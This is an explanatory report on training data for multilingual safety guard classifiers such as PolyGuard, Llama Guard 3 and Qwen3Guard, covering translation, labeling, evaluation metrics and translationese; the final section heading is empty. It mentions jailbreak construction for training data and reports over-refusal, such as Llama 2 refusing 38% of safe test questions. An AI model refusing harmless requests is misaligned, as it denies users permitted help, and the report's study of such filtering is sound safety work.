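# Translated and natively collected training data for multilingual guard classifiers

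## What is a guard classifier, and what counts as translated or native training data?

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that labels a message to an AI chatbot, or the chatbot's answer, as safe or unsafe. Most guards are language models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labeled examples) for this job. Companies use them to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and researchers use them to score other models' answers in safety tests. Guards that work in many languages include PolyGuard, from a group centered on Carnegie Mellon University; Llama Guard 3, from Meta; and Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team.

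Labeled safety data is plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages. Developers usually fill the gap by machine-translating English data, and some add a smaller amount of text that people originally wrote in the other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for ten African languages, notes that recent work on guards has relied heavily on machine-translated data. However, people who use chatbots in Thai or Polish mostly write their messages directly in those languages.

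### What goes in and what comes out

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the first of Meta's guards, introduced the basic design. The model's input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's answer, the conversation, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the relevant categories on a second line. The probability it assigns to the first word also serves as a score, so an operator can make the filter stricter or laxer by changing a threshold.

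Prompts and answers need separate labels because a safe question can get an unsafe answer. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo.

Later guards also report whether the chatbot refused. This matters because refusing a harmless request, such as how to gut a fish, is safe but useless. *WildGuard* (2024) uses one model to detect harm in the prompt, harm in the answer, and refusal. The guard in *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) takes a prompt and, optionally, an answer. It returns a harm label and a list of categories for each text, plus the refusal label. Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025) adds a middle level, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force.

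### Guards as graders

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that researchers give a chatbot to count how often it responds badly, and someone has to read the responses. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) labeled the replies to 450 English prompts by hand because refusals take many forms and differ from model to model. Three of them did the labeling, with two labels per reply.

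That is manageable for a few hundred prompts in one language. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) assembled 45,000 items in 12 languages and tested nine models. If every model answered every item once, speakers of languages from Hungarian to Malay would have 405,000 answers to read. So when a model fails to refuse a harmful prompt, OpenAI's moderation service and openly available guards, rather than people, assess the answer.

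*LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), which describes a machine-translated benchmark named M-ALERT, writes the grading procedure as s = J(p, r), where a judge J takes a prompt p and a response r and returns a safety score s. A guard used as J is a grader, but a general-purpose language model can also be used as J. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2, which agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 responses to jailbreaks (prompts disguised to get past a model's safeguards). Guards are smaller and need less compute; the largest Qwen3Guard has 8 billion parameters. But J's errors distort the results. If a grader misses more harm in Thai than in English, every chatbot it grades will look safer in Thai than it is.

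### Where the text came from

Descriptions of multilingual safety data often run together two matters: who or what wrote the text, and who or what decided that it was unsafe. The text can have four kinds of origin. Take the harmless English question "How do I kill time at O'Hare?" and four invented German counterparts:

| Kind of text | German | Closest English | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
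| Translated | Wie töte ich Zeit am O'Hare? | How do I kill time at O'Hare? | A machine or a person translated the English question |
| Adapted | Wie töte ich Zeit am Frankfurter Flughafen? | How do I kill time at Frankfurt Airport? | An editor replaced the airport, then translated |
| In-language synthetic | Wie kann ich mir am Frankfurter Flughafen die Zeit vertreiben? | How can I pass the time at Frankfurt Airport? | A language model wrote it directly in German |
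| Native | 4h aufenthalt in ffm, wie schlag ich da die zeit tot | 4h layover in frankfurt, how do i kill the time there | A traveler typed it into a chatbot |

A good translation system would probably handle this idiom better. The example uses the literal *töten*, the ordinary verb for killing, to exaggerate the effect and make it visible. German has its own violent idiom for killing time, *die Zeit totschlagen*, "to beat time to death". In everyday word order the verb splits into two separated parts, as in the last row. If a guard's German training data is all translated, it may contain harmless uses of *töten* but none of *totschlagen*.

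Real datasets do not always fit one row. Ning and colleagues use three of these kinds, with nearly the same definitions: native data originated in the target language, translated data comes from English safety sets, and "transcreated" data is translated and then localized. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) also adapts its data, but before translation. A language model rewrites the English item, replacing names, places, idioms, festivals and food, and Google Translate then translates the result. Because all the rewriting happens in English, the method can change what a sentence is about but has little control over whether it is worded as a Hindi or Thai speaker would word it, a limit that Joshi and colleagues acknowledge.

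*UbuntuGuard* is harder to classify as translated or native. Its dialogues are based on prompts that the project sourced locally in Africa, but the African-language versions come from Google Translate.

In-language synthetic data is text that a language model writes directly in the target language, without translation. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models extract safety rules from regulations in 13 language settings and then write test items in the same language as the regulation. Choi and colleagues had a language model with web search look for harms particular to each of ten countries, and two native speakers per country then chose among the candidates. One of the Korean topics is fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants hand over a large lump-sum deposit. Translating a general English prompt about scams would not produce this topic. Although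 these items are in the local language and native speakers approved them, calling them native would obscure the fact that a machine wrote them, which may matter for training.

### Where the label came from

People are the most obvious source of labels. For the first Llama Guard, Meta's in-house red team, staff who probe models for weaknesses, labeled 13,997 prompts and responses. Few teams building multilingual datasets can afford this. In PolyGuard's training data, the translated items keep the labels of their English originals, which is called label copying. The native part consists of real chat logs that Kumar and colleagues labeled with GPT-4o, so native text may not have been judged by any native speaker. Qwen labeled its unlabeled data by having several of its own models vote, using a small set of human labels as the reference.

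Labels that language models agree on don't always match human labels. Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if at least four of five language models gave it the same label. They recruited people to label samples in their first language, and those labels matched the models' 81.6% of the time. Some of the mismatch is surely ordinary disagreement over borderline items, which the benchmark includes on purpose.

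A guard can also affect which texts enter a dataset before anyone labels them. Ning and colleagues gathered native text from forums and social media, then used two guards, including Llama Guard 3, to filter it for harmful content. Harmful text that both guards missed was less likely to enter the benchmark, even if its language was authentic.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a guard labels 100 items, of which 40 are unsafe and 60 safe:

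| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Safe items | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Four measures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags: 32 / 40 = 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags: 12 / 60 = 20%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe: 32 / 44 = 72.7%.
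- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 76.2%.

Most papers on guards report F1, which depends on the mix of safe and unsafe items as well as on the guard. If the same guard classifies 10 unsafe items and 90 safe ones, with recall and false positive rate unchanged, it flags 8 unsafe items and 18 safe ones. Precision drops to 30.8% and F1 to 44.4%. F1 scores from benchmarks with different shares of unsafe items are therefore not directly comparable.

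Some benchmarks contain only unsafe items. Without the 60 safe items in the table, the false positive rate can't be calculated, and precision is automatically 100% because every flag is correct. The guard's F1 rises to 88.9% although its behavior has not changed, and a program that always printed "unsafe" would have an F1 of 100%. Such a benchmark can measure only recall, which is what Kumar and colleagues report for a collection of unsafe samples assembled by the evaluation company Patronus AI.

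Over-flagging can be measured only on safe items, preferably ones that resemble unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 such items to test chatbots rather than guards, including questions about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program). They also wrote 200 unsafe counterparts, such as questions about killing a person. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions, which Röttger and colleagues attribute to oversensitivity to particular words. A guard can make the same mistake, and the Qwen team tried to prevent it by pairing training prompts of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake".

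All these measures treat the benchmark's labels as correct, but benchmarks differ in what they label unsafe. A guard's score therefore depends partly on how closely its policy matches the benchmark's. For example, items that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On prompts from Aegis, a dataset with a strict policy, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which is more permissive, the same model has an F1 of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

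### Translationese, and tests that resemble the training data

Translation leaves regular traces in text, and linguists call the result translationese. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) traces the term to Martin Gellerstam's 1986 work. Some traces, such as word order, come from the source language. Others come from the process of translation itself, which tends to make text simpler, more explicit and more conventional, and to replace slang with more standard wording. Machine translation narrows the vocabulary further.

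Software can detect translated text even when readers may not notice it. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on features such as function words, punctuation and sequences of parts of speech. On speeches from the European Parliament, the classifiers distinguished translated from original German and Spanish text more than 99% of the time. Accuracy was 87.5% for Pashto, which had far less data. The German and Spanish passages were about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so a one-line chatbot prompt would contain much less evidence of translation.

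The same classifiers also detected translationese in text that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, both now old models, wrote directly in the target language. They detected it even in the models' English text, which suggests that they were partly detecting machine style rather than translation, but the signal was stronger in the other languages. This finding is the main reason to keep in-language synthetic data separate from native data.

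Training on translated text makes models measurably worse, at least small general-purpose ones. Kunz trained models on English machine-translated from 24 languages and compared them with models trained on native English. None of the models trained on translations predicted native English text as well. With more data, the gap nearly closed on news text but stayed wide on general web text, where the native model also had the advantage of having trained on the same web collection. It is an open question whether translated training data has a similar effect on a guard, which only classifies text, and this experiment cannot settle it.

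An in-distribution test draws on the same sources as the classifier's training data, which gives the classifier an advantage. An out-of-distribution test draws on other sources. Inan and colleagues ran both kinds, first on a random quarter of their own labeled data and then on public datasets with different harm categories. Kumar and colleagues describe their benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts, as in-distribution for PolyGuard because they translated it from the test portion of the same English dataset whose training portion they also translated.

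The distinction is a matter of degree. A test can differ from the training data in topic, policy, language, length or the origin of its text, and resemble it in everything else. For instance, Kumar and colleagues suspect that short prompts explain why commercial moderation services beat PolyGuard on two outside benchmarks. Earlier research that Kunz reviews found translated tests easier than native ones, which inflates scores.

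Anyone who builds or relies on a multilingual guard faces two questions. Which kind of training data enables a guard to detect harm in text unlike the text it was trained on? And how reliable is a guard's score, or its assessment of another model, when the test and training data share an English source, traces of translation and the origin of their labels?

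## What were PolyGuard, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard trained on?

Most of PolyGuard's training data is machine-translated, and its developers explain in some detail where it came from. Qwen also used machine translation for Qwen3Guard but has not published how much of the data is translated. Meta, which has disclosed the least, does not mention translation in its descriptions of Llama Guard 3's data, so readers cannot tell whether the model was trained on translated text.

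### PolyGuard

Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Czech and Swedish. They describe 1.47 million of these as machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset. The other 0.43 million are real conversations between people and chatbots.

PolyGuard's 1.47 million samples from WildGuardMix almost certainly include the English originals. WildGuardMix's training set has 86,759 items. Sixteen translations of each would make 1,388,144 samples, and adding the originals brings the total to 1,474,903, which matches the published figure. By this count, about 73% of PolyGuard's samples are translations, 4.5% are original English items and 22.5% are chat logs.

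The translated samples repeat the same items in different languages, so they are less varied than one would expect from their number. Counted by distinct content, the chat logs are the larger part of the training set, with up to 430,000 conversations compared with about 87,000 WildGuardMix items.

#### The English source

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and two universities built WildGuardMix to train their own guard. According to the counts in *WildGuard*, language models produced 75,380 of the 86,759 training items (87%). The rest are prompts that people wrote, 9,491 (11%) for earlier safety datasets and 1,888 (2%) in ordinary use of chatbots.

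The synthetic items came about roughly as follows:

1. A generation pipeline produced harmful requests in 13 categories, covering privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. GPT-4 wrote harmless requests that look harmful or touch on sensitive subjects.
2. The researchers had more than half of the requests rewritten as jailbreaks, each combining two to seven tricks found in real chat logs.
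3. For 17,821 of the requests, language models supplied two answers, one under an instruction to comply and one under an instruction to refuse.
4. GPT-4 labeled the results, and the researchers moved items whose labels did not match the intended ones. In a check of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 92% of labels for harm in the prompt, 82% for harm in the answer and 95% for refusal.

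PolyGuard's training data covers 17 languages, so one request with two answers becomes 34 training samples. More than half of the English items (48,783) are prompts with no answer, so Kumar and colleagues' description of their data as prompt-output pairs is imprecise.

A model, rather than a person, wrote the English originals of most of PolyGuard's translated text, and another model translated them. The text therefore probably carries traces of both translation and the machine style that Valentini and colleagues detected even in models' English.

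#### Who labeled it

WildGuardMix already had labels for harm and refusal, but PolyGuard also had to learn harm categories. Kumar and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o to assign categories to the English items. They resolved conflicts using the existing labels and a third judge, Llama 3.1 405B. That judge tended to flag items, which made harm categories more common in the final labels. Each translation received the same labels as its English original.

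Llama Guard 3 helped label PolyGuard's training data, so agreement between the two guards on an item is weaker evidence than agreement between guards with unrelated training. It is hard to tell how much weaker, because the original labels and two other models also affected the labelling.

#### The chat logs

The 0.43 million conversations come from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M (conversations with various chatbots) and WildChat (conversations with ChatGPT). Only GPT-4o labeled them, because Llama Guard 3 performed poorly on multilingual samples.

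These logs are the native part of PolyGuard's data, but only the prompts can count as native, because the chatbots' answers are in-language synthetic text. Some of the prompts may not be native either, since people also write to chatbots in a second language or paste in machine-translated text.

Kumar and colleagues do not break down the chat logs by language, so readers can't tell from the paper how many of these conversations are in English, or whether Thai or Czech has thousands of them or only a few.

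The two parts of the training set also differ in more than translation:

- **Author of the prompts.** Language models wrote most of the WildGuardMix prompts, and people wrote the ones in the chat logs.
- **Subject.** The most common harm categories in WildGuardMix are non-violent crimes and hate. In the chat logs they are sex crimes and sexual content.
- **Labels.** Several models and the existing labels decided the categories in WildGuardMix, while GPT-4o decided everything in the chat logs.

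Translation is only one possible reason why a guard trained on one part might behave differently from a guard trained on the other. The parts are also not completely separate, because WildGuardMix took its real prompts and its jailbreak tricks from the same two chat collections.

PolyGuard covers 17 languages, none of them low-resource. Kumar and colleagues say this is because their method relies on multilingual models, which are not good enough in low-resource languages. Translation can make up for missing safety data only where the translation is good, so it helps least in the languages that need data most.

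### Llama Guard 3

Meta has published only a few paragraphs about Llama Guard 3's training data, mainly in the model card *Llama-Guard-3-8B* (a model card is a short technical description that accompanies a model). The card lists eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

For Llama Guard 3's English data, Meta reused the first Llama Guard's data, which consists of Llama models' answers to prompts from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. The human-written part of WildGuardMix also includes prompts from HH-RLHF, so PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 share an English source.

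For the other languages, Meta collected "additional human and synthetically generated data" consisting of conversations with one or more turns. To reduce false alarms, it also assembled multilingual prompts that are harmless but that chatbots are likely to refuse, along with responses.

The quoted phrase does not specify whether the data was translated. "Human" data in Thai might be messages that Thai speakers wrote, or English messages that people translated. "Synthetically generated" data might be text that a model wrote in Thai, or the output of a translation system. Meta does not report the number of samples, the share of each language or the ratio of human to synthetic data.

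Meta discloses slightly more about the labels. Chatbots with safety training seldom produce harmful answers, so Meta's engineers wrote instructions to keep a model from refusing, and Llama 3 labeled the answers. People and Llama 3 both helped clean the collected samples. Prompts were harder to label than answers, and human labels for prompts were slightly better than Llama 3's, especially in borderline cases.

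#### What Meta said about its chat model

Meta's comments on translated training data are about the Llama 3 chat model. When fine-tuning it, Meta tried to avoid machine-translated text because of translationese and possible biases involving names, gender and culture. Meta also did not want the model to see only tasks rooted in English-speaking culture.

It made one exception, for synthetic mathematical reasoning problems, because their simple language caused few translation errors. Translated reasoning data made up 34.6% of the chat model's multilingual fine-tuning data, while data annotated by linguists and native speakers made up 2.4%. Most of the remainder came from datasets for other language tasks, and the rest was selected from the model's own answers.

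Meta also reported that safety knowledge in English does not readily transfer to other languages. Some languages benefited from safety data in other languages, but some needed more data of their own. Meta concluded that it had to collect good safety data for each language. It did not publish figures for how much safety knowledge transferred.

**All of this concerns Meta's chat model rather than Llama Guard 3.** Meta reused some of the chat model's safety data to train the guard, but it also collected data specifically for the guard and has not said that the same rule applied to that data. The reasons for the rule also fit a guard less well. A chat model trained on stilted Thai may write stilted Thai, whereas a guard only outputs a verdict and a list of categories. The finding on transfer seems more relevant, since a guard also has to apply a safety policy in each language. However, Meta did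 not test the guard in those experiments.

### Qwen3Guard

Qwen trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million samples, of which 41% are for judging prompts and 59% for judging answers. (These figures are for the version that reads complete messages; another version checks an answer while a chatbot is still writing it.) The data is unevenly spread across languages:

| Language | Share of samples | Approximate number |
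|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 26.6% | 317,000 |
| English | 21.9% | 261,000 |
| Korean | 9.9% | 118,000 |
| Indonesian | 5.4% | 64,000 |
| Russian | 5.4% | 64,000 |
| Japanese | 4.8% | 57,000 |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 56,000 |
| German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Thai | 2.5–3.0% each | 30,000–36,000 each |
| All others | 4.6% | 55,000 |

The sample counts are calculated from the published percentages. Qwen lists 5.64% for "all others", but the separate shares for prompts and answers add up to 4.64%, and only 4.64% brings the total to 100%.

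#### Where the text came from

Qwen3Guard's training samples are a mixture of human-annotated and synthetic data, but Qwen does not give the proportions. To make prompts, its team collected examples for each type of harm and had language models write more. The team sometimes required the models to use particular words, such as "TNT" and "black powder" for explosives.

People wrote some of the answers and models wrote others. For harmful answers, the team used models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. It also included the reasoning that some models write out before answering, so that the guard would learn to judge it.

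The team then used Qwen-MT, the company's translation model, to translate "the original content" into 15 additional languages, but does not name the original languages. If they were Chinese and English, the 15 languages account for the remaining 51% of the data. The table names 11 of them, which leaves four for the last row. These numbers are consistent with all of this text being translated, but some of it could have been written or generated directly in languages such as Korean or Arabic. It is also unclear whether the Chinese samples, the largest group, are native, synthetic or both.

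Qwen says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. If the training data covers only 17 of them, the guard has no safety examples in the other 102, and its performance in those depends on what it learned from other languages and from its base model.

#### Who labeled it

Qwen's models assigned the initial safety labels by vote, and these labels had an F1 above 0.9 against a set of human labels. Qwen does not report this figure by language, so the labels could be less accurate in Thai or Arabic.

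The team then revised the labels:

1. It divided the training data into two halves.
2. On each half it trained a strict model, inclined to answer "unsafe", and a loose one, inclined to answer "safe".
3. These models labeled the half they had not seen. Where their verdicts conflicted, the item became "controversial".
4. The team split the data again and trained models on one part to correct labels in the other, with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the teacher.

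The models in step 2 are trained on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, but the report is inconsistent about the effect. It says in one place that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, and in another that they produce the strict model.

Qwen3Guard's revision covered the whole training set, so models presumably judged the translated items again in their translated form. This could have caught translations that accidentally made a harmful request harmless, which would keep the label "unsafe" in PolyGuard's data. The check was weaker if a prompt and its translations ended up in different halves, because the models would already have been trained on the same request and its label in another language. Qwen does not say whether it kept all versions of a prompt in the same half.

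Qwen models also took part in nearly every stage. They wrote some of the harmful answers, translated and labeled the text, and served as the guard's base model. A mistake that Qwen models tend to share, such as misreading a slang term, could therefore go uncorrected through all of these stages. Only the human labels and manual spot checks are independent of Qwen models.

### The three compared

| | PolyGuard | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard |
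|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 1.91 million samples | Undisclosed | More than 1.19 million samples |
| **Languages** | 17, with about 87,000 WildGuardMix samples in each, plus chat logs | 8 supported | 13 named, plus others; about half Chinese and English; 119 said to be supported |
| **Source of the text** | Mostly synthetic English text and its translations; real chat logs | English conversations; "human and synthetically generated" data in other languages | Human and synthetic text, part of it translated into 15 languages |
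| **Labeler** | For WildGuardMix: existing labels, Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, copied to translations. For chat logs: GPT-4o | People and Llama 3 | Qwen models by vote, checked against some human labels and later revised by models |
| **Undisclosed** | Languages of the chat logs | Size, language shares, human share, any use of translation | Human share, translated share, original languages |

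PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard divide their training data among languages very differently. PolyGuard has about 87,000 Thai samples from WildGuardMix alone, nearly three times Qwen3Guard's Thai total. Qwen3Guard probably has more Chinese data, with 317,000 samples compared with PolyGuard's 87,000 before any chat logs are counted.

None of the three has a published figure for how much non-English training text was both written and labeled by native speakers. For PolyGuard, the amount is effectively zero. Llama Guard 3 may have been trained on a substantial amount of such text, or very little.

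### What newer guards disclose

Meta was more explicit about the training data for its next guard, Llama Guard 4. In the model card, *llama-guard-4-12b*, Meta reports that it combined data from two Llama Guard 3 models with new material. The new multilingual data was "both written by expert human annotators and translated from English". Meta therefore used translations in this guard despite its reluctance to fine-tune its chat model on them. That makes it more plausible that Llama Guard 3 was also trained on translated data, but it is equally possible that Meta added translations only for the newer model.

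Secondhand descriptions can leave out this kind of detail. NVIDIA also offers Llama Guard 4 to developers, and its summary of the model, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, lists the collection method as "human-annotated multilingual data and multi-image training data" and the labeling method as "human". Neither entry mentions that some of the text was translated.

NVIDIA is more open about using translation for its own guard. The model card, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* (2025), lists three sources of training data for the guard's nine languages: English samples from an earlier NVIDIA dataset, translations of those samples, and synthetic samples that two Mixtral models generated and a Qwen model labeled. NVIDIA used Joshi and colleagues' CultureGuard method, so some of the translated text is also adapted. NVIDIA says that "human annotators did not curate any new data" because of the project's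 sensitive nature.

The most recent example is *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, Qwen's parent company. After early tests showed weaker results in several language families, including Slavic and Uralic, the team used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to translate BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, into 25 languages, including Swahili, Estonian and Hebrew. The full training set has 2.8 million samples, but that figure is inflated compared with PolyGuard's because the team presented each item with several sets of instructions.

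All three newer guards use translated data, and *UbuntuGuard* (2026) says the field as a whole relies on it. Translation was therefore still common in 2026, though three guards are too few to show how common. Only Meta mentions having people write new text in other languages.

At least one project, *YuFeng-XGuard*, copied labels more carefully. It used another language model to compare each translation with its original, and discarded the item if the original label no longer fitted. This removes some translations whose meaning has changed, if the checking model understands the target language well enough to detect the change.

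## How is English safety data translated, and what gets lost?

PolyGuard's translations are better documented than those of the other two guards. Kumar and colleagues name the translation models they used, had people and GPT-4o assess samples of the output, and retrained the guard without the poor translations to measure their effect.

### One item through PolyGuard's pipeline

Take an invented English prompt with the label "unsafe": "My neighbor's dog barks all night. How do I put it down without anyone noticing?" It would become German training data in four steps:

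1. A program called BlingFire splits the text into chunks, because some WildGuardMix texts are too long for a translation model to take in at once.
2. A translation model translates each chunk separately. For German, Chinese, Dutch, French, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, Kumar and colleagues used TowerInstruct-7B, a language model specialized in translation. For Arabic, Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Swedish and Thai they used NLLB-3.3B, a Meta model that covers more languages.
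3. The program joins the translated chunks.
4. The German text receives the labels of the English original.

If the two sentences end up in different chunks, TowerInstruct translates "How do I put it down without anyone noticing?" without the sentence that mentions the dog. It might produce *Wie lege ich es hin, ohne dass es jemand merkt?*, which means "How do I lay it down without anyone noticing?" The German verb for putting an animal down is *einschläfern*. The rejoined German prompt then contains a complaint about a dog and an odd but harmless question, yet it is still labeled "unsafe".

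Longer chunks would avoid this bad case by keeping the two sentences together. Kumar and colleagues do not give the chunk length.

Label copying assumes that the right label for an English text is also right for every translation of it. It also multiplies any mistakes in the English labels. If GPT-4 mislabeled an English answer, all 17 language versions have the same wrong label, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. A translation error may do less damage, since a mistake in the German text doesn't affect the other 16 versions.

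PolyGuard translated its test set, PolyGuardPrompts, more carefully than its training data. GPT-4o drafted each translation, criticized it, and then revised it. This extra work was feasible because the test set has only 29,000 samples, compared with well over a million for training. As a result, the guard is trained on rougher translations than it is tested on. The test labels are also copied from the English originals, so if GPT-4o mistranslated a harmful prompt into a harmless one, a guard that correctly called it safe would be marked wrong.

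### How good are the translations?

#### The human check

Kumar and colleagues recruited 191 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to check 50 items in each of the 16 languages other than English. For each item, three people rated the translation from 0 to 100 and labeled both the English text and the translation as harmful or safe. The average rating was 81.15, with language averages ranging from 76.4 for Japanese to 84.7 for Hindi.

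To measure how far the annotators agreed on safety, the team used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random labeling. The average for the safety labels was 0.46. If half of the items are harmful, chance disagreement is about 50%, so an alpha of 0.46 means two annotators disagreed on roughly 27% of items. The alphas for individual languages have a slightly lower mean, 0.41, and none is above 0.48.

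The annotators disagreed because they had different ideas of what counts as harmful. Translation did not cause the disagreement, since they disagreed just as much about the English texts.

The team then took the majority label for each English text and compared it with the majority label for its translation. Here the average alpha was 0.94. With 50 items per language, it is possible to work out roughly how many labels changed:

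| Alpha | Labels that changed, out of 50 | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | French, Spanish, Swedish |
| 0.96 | 1 | Arabic, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Korean, Polish, Russian |
| 0.91–0.92 | 2 | Chinese, German, Italian, Portuguese, Thai |
| 0.76 | 6 | Japanese |

That makes about 23 changed labels among 800 items, or 3%. (The counts assume that about half of the items are harmful.)

A sample of 50 can reveal a translation system that fails most of the time, but it is too small to measure rare errors. Even in languages where no label changed, such as French, the true rate of label changes could be as high as 6%, or about 5,200 of the 86,759 WildGuardMix items in that language. For Japanese, the rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%.

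Kumar and colleagues balanced the sample between training and test translations, prompts and answers, and harmful and harmless items, which leaves only about six harmful training answers per language. GPT-4o translated the test half, so the training translations may be worse than the sample's averages suggest. If all 23 changed labels were in the training half, nearly 6% of the labels there would have changed.

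The annotators labeled the English text and its translation together, which probably raised the agreement between the two sets of labels. An annotator who has just read in English that the neighbor wants to put a dog down will understand the odd German question the same way, but a German speaker who saw only the translation might not.

Annotators also needed only to be fluent, not native speakers. Ten of the 191 described themselves as Asian, while the Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai samples needed 75 batches of annotations in total. Ethnicity is a poor guide to language, but second-language speakers may well have annotated many of these samples, and they are less likely than native speakers to notice that a translation sounds wrong.

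#### GPT-4o's verdicts

To compare the two translation models, the team had both translate the WildGuardMix test items and asked GPT-4o to rate each result as entirely correct, almost correct or bad. These are the averages for the nine languages that TowerInstruct supports, calculated from the published counts of about 1,725 items per language:

| Text | Translation model | Entirely correct | Almost correct | Bad |
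|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | TowerInstruct | 80% | 15% | 4% |
| Prompts | NLLB | 73% | 19% | 7% |
| Answers | TowerInstruct | 34% | 60% | 6% |
| Answers | NLLB | 44% | 43% | 13% |

Both models did much worse on chatbots' answers than on prompts, probably in large part because answers are longer. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an error, a one-sentence prompt has no errors 95% of the time, and a ten-sentence answer only 60%. Most of these errors won't change whether the answer is harmful, but some will, such as dropping the "not" from a refusal.

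When translating answers, TowerInstruct produced fewer bad translations than NLLB in all nine languages except Korean, but NLLB produced more entirely correct ones in all except Chinese. Kumar and colleagues' claim that TowerInstruct consistently outperforms NLLB in these languages is therefore only partly true for answers. A team that mainly wanted to avoid bad translations would still choose TowerInstruct.

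TowerInstruct failed outside its supported languages. GPT-4o rated 1,691 of its 1,725 Hindi prompts as bad. It judged 85% of NLLB's Hindi prompts and 75% of its Hindi answers entirely correct, which fits the high ratings that people gave the Hindi translations. The team published these verdicts for only Hindi among the seven NLLB languages, so there are none for Japanese, which did worst in the human check.

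#### Removing the poor translations

If a guard learns the wrong patterns from bad translations, removing them should help. Having GPT-4o rate every training translation would have cost too much, so the team trained a smaller model to imitate its ratings. The smaller model agreed with GPT-4o on 82% of a held-out set. It flagged 73% of the translations that GPT-4o had rated bad, but 30% of the translations it flagged were not bad by GPT-4o's ratings.

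The team then retrained two versions of PolyGuard on the filtered data, one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one on Mistral's Ministral. The Qwen2.5 version got worse on most test datasets and the Ministral version got better.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that training on poor translations helped the Qwen2.5 version handle the messy text in the tests. They point out that harmful writing is so often low in quality that people who clean web text for training use lists of banned words to improve it.

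The explanation is possible but weak. Both versions had the same training data and tests, so both should have benefited from the resemblance. The messiness also differs, since a translation model usually spells correctly but may get the meaning wrong, while an angry forum post may be full of misspellings but still clear. At least one test does contain translation noise, though, because Google Translate produced the non-English versions of OpenAI's moderation dataset.

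Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because Kumar and colleagues ran each evaluation only once. Others may arise because the filter makes the training set smaller and changes its composition, since long answers are more likely to contain errors. They do not report how much data the filter removed. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of randomly chosen translations of similar length, repeat the training several times, and score the messy and clean test items separately.

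### What happens to the wording

A translation can preserve a prompt's meaning and label and still be unlike anything a native speaker would type. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard from the company Astroware AI, reports that large language models translated terse or slangy requests into polished, formal sentences unless given special instructions.

A tidy German translation of the English prompt "yo how do i jack a car lol" would be *Wie kann ich ein Auto stehlen?* ("How can I steal a car?"), and the label "unsafe" would still be right. But a German teenager might type *wie knackt man n auto lol*, with a slang verb for breaking into a car and a clipped article. A guard trained only on tidy translations would have to rely on its base model's pretraining to recognize this wording.

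Insults probably lose more in translation, because much of their harm is in the choice of word. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that machine translation can change how toxic a text is, but none of their checks measured this directly. They asked annotators for one overall quality score and a choice between "harmful" and "safe", so a vicious insult that became a mild one could pass if it still seemed harmful.

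Translation also removes code-mixing, the use of two languages in one message. An English prompt normally comes out entirely in Hindi, but many Hindi speakers mix in English and write Hindi in Latin letters. *HaloGuard 1.0* deliberately excludes such mixing. Its instructions for Hindi require the Devanagari script and forbid the romanized mixture known as Hinglish. The paper lists mixed-language attacks among the guard's weaknesses.

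PolyGuard's results on text that mixes English with other languages are inconsistent. On one set of harmful prompts, the F1 of the Qwen2.5 version fell from 94.1 on English text to 88.6 when researchers mixed in other languages. On the Aegis dataset, its F1 was 87.9 on English text, 85.1 on mixed text and 83.0 on fully translated text. It may have done better on mixed text than on translations because the remaining English words helped it. The mixed prompts are artificial, and bilingual speakers may mix languages differently.

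### Harms that the English data lacks

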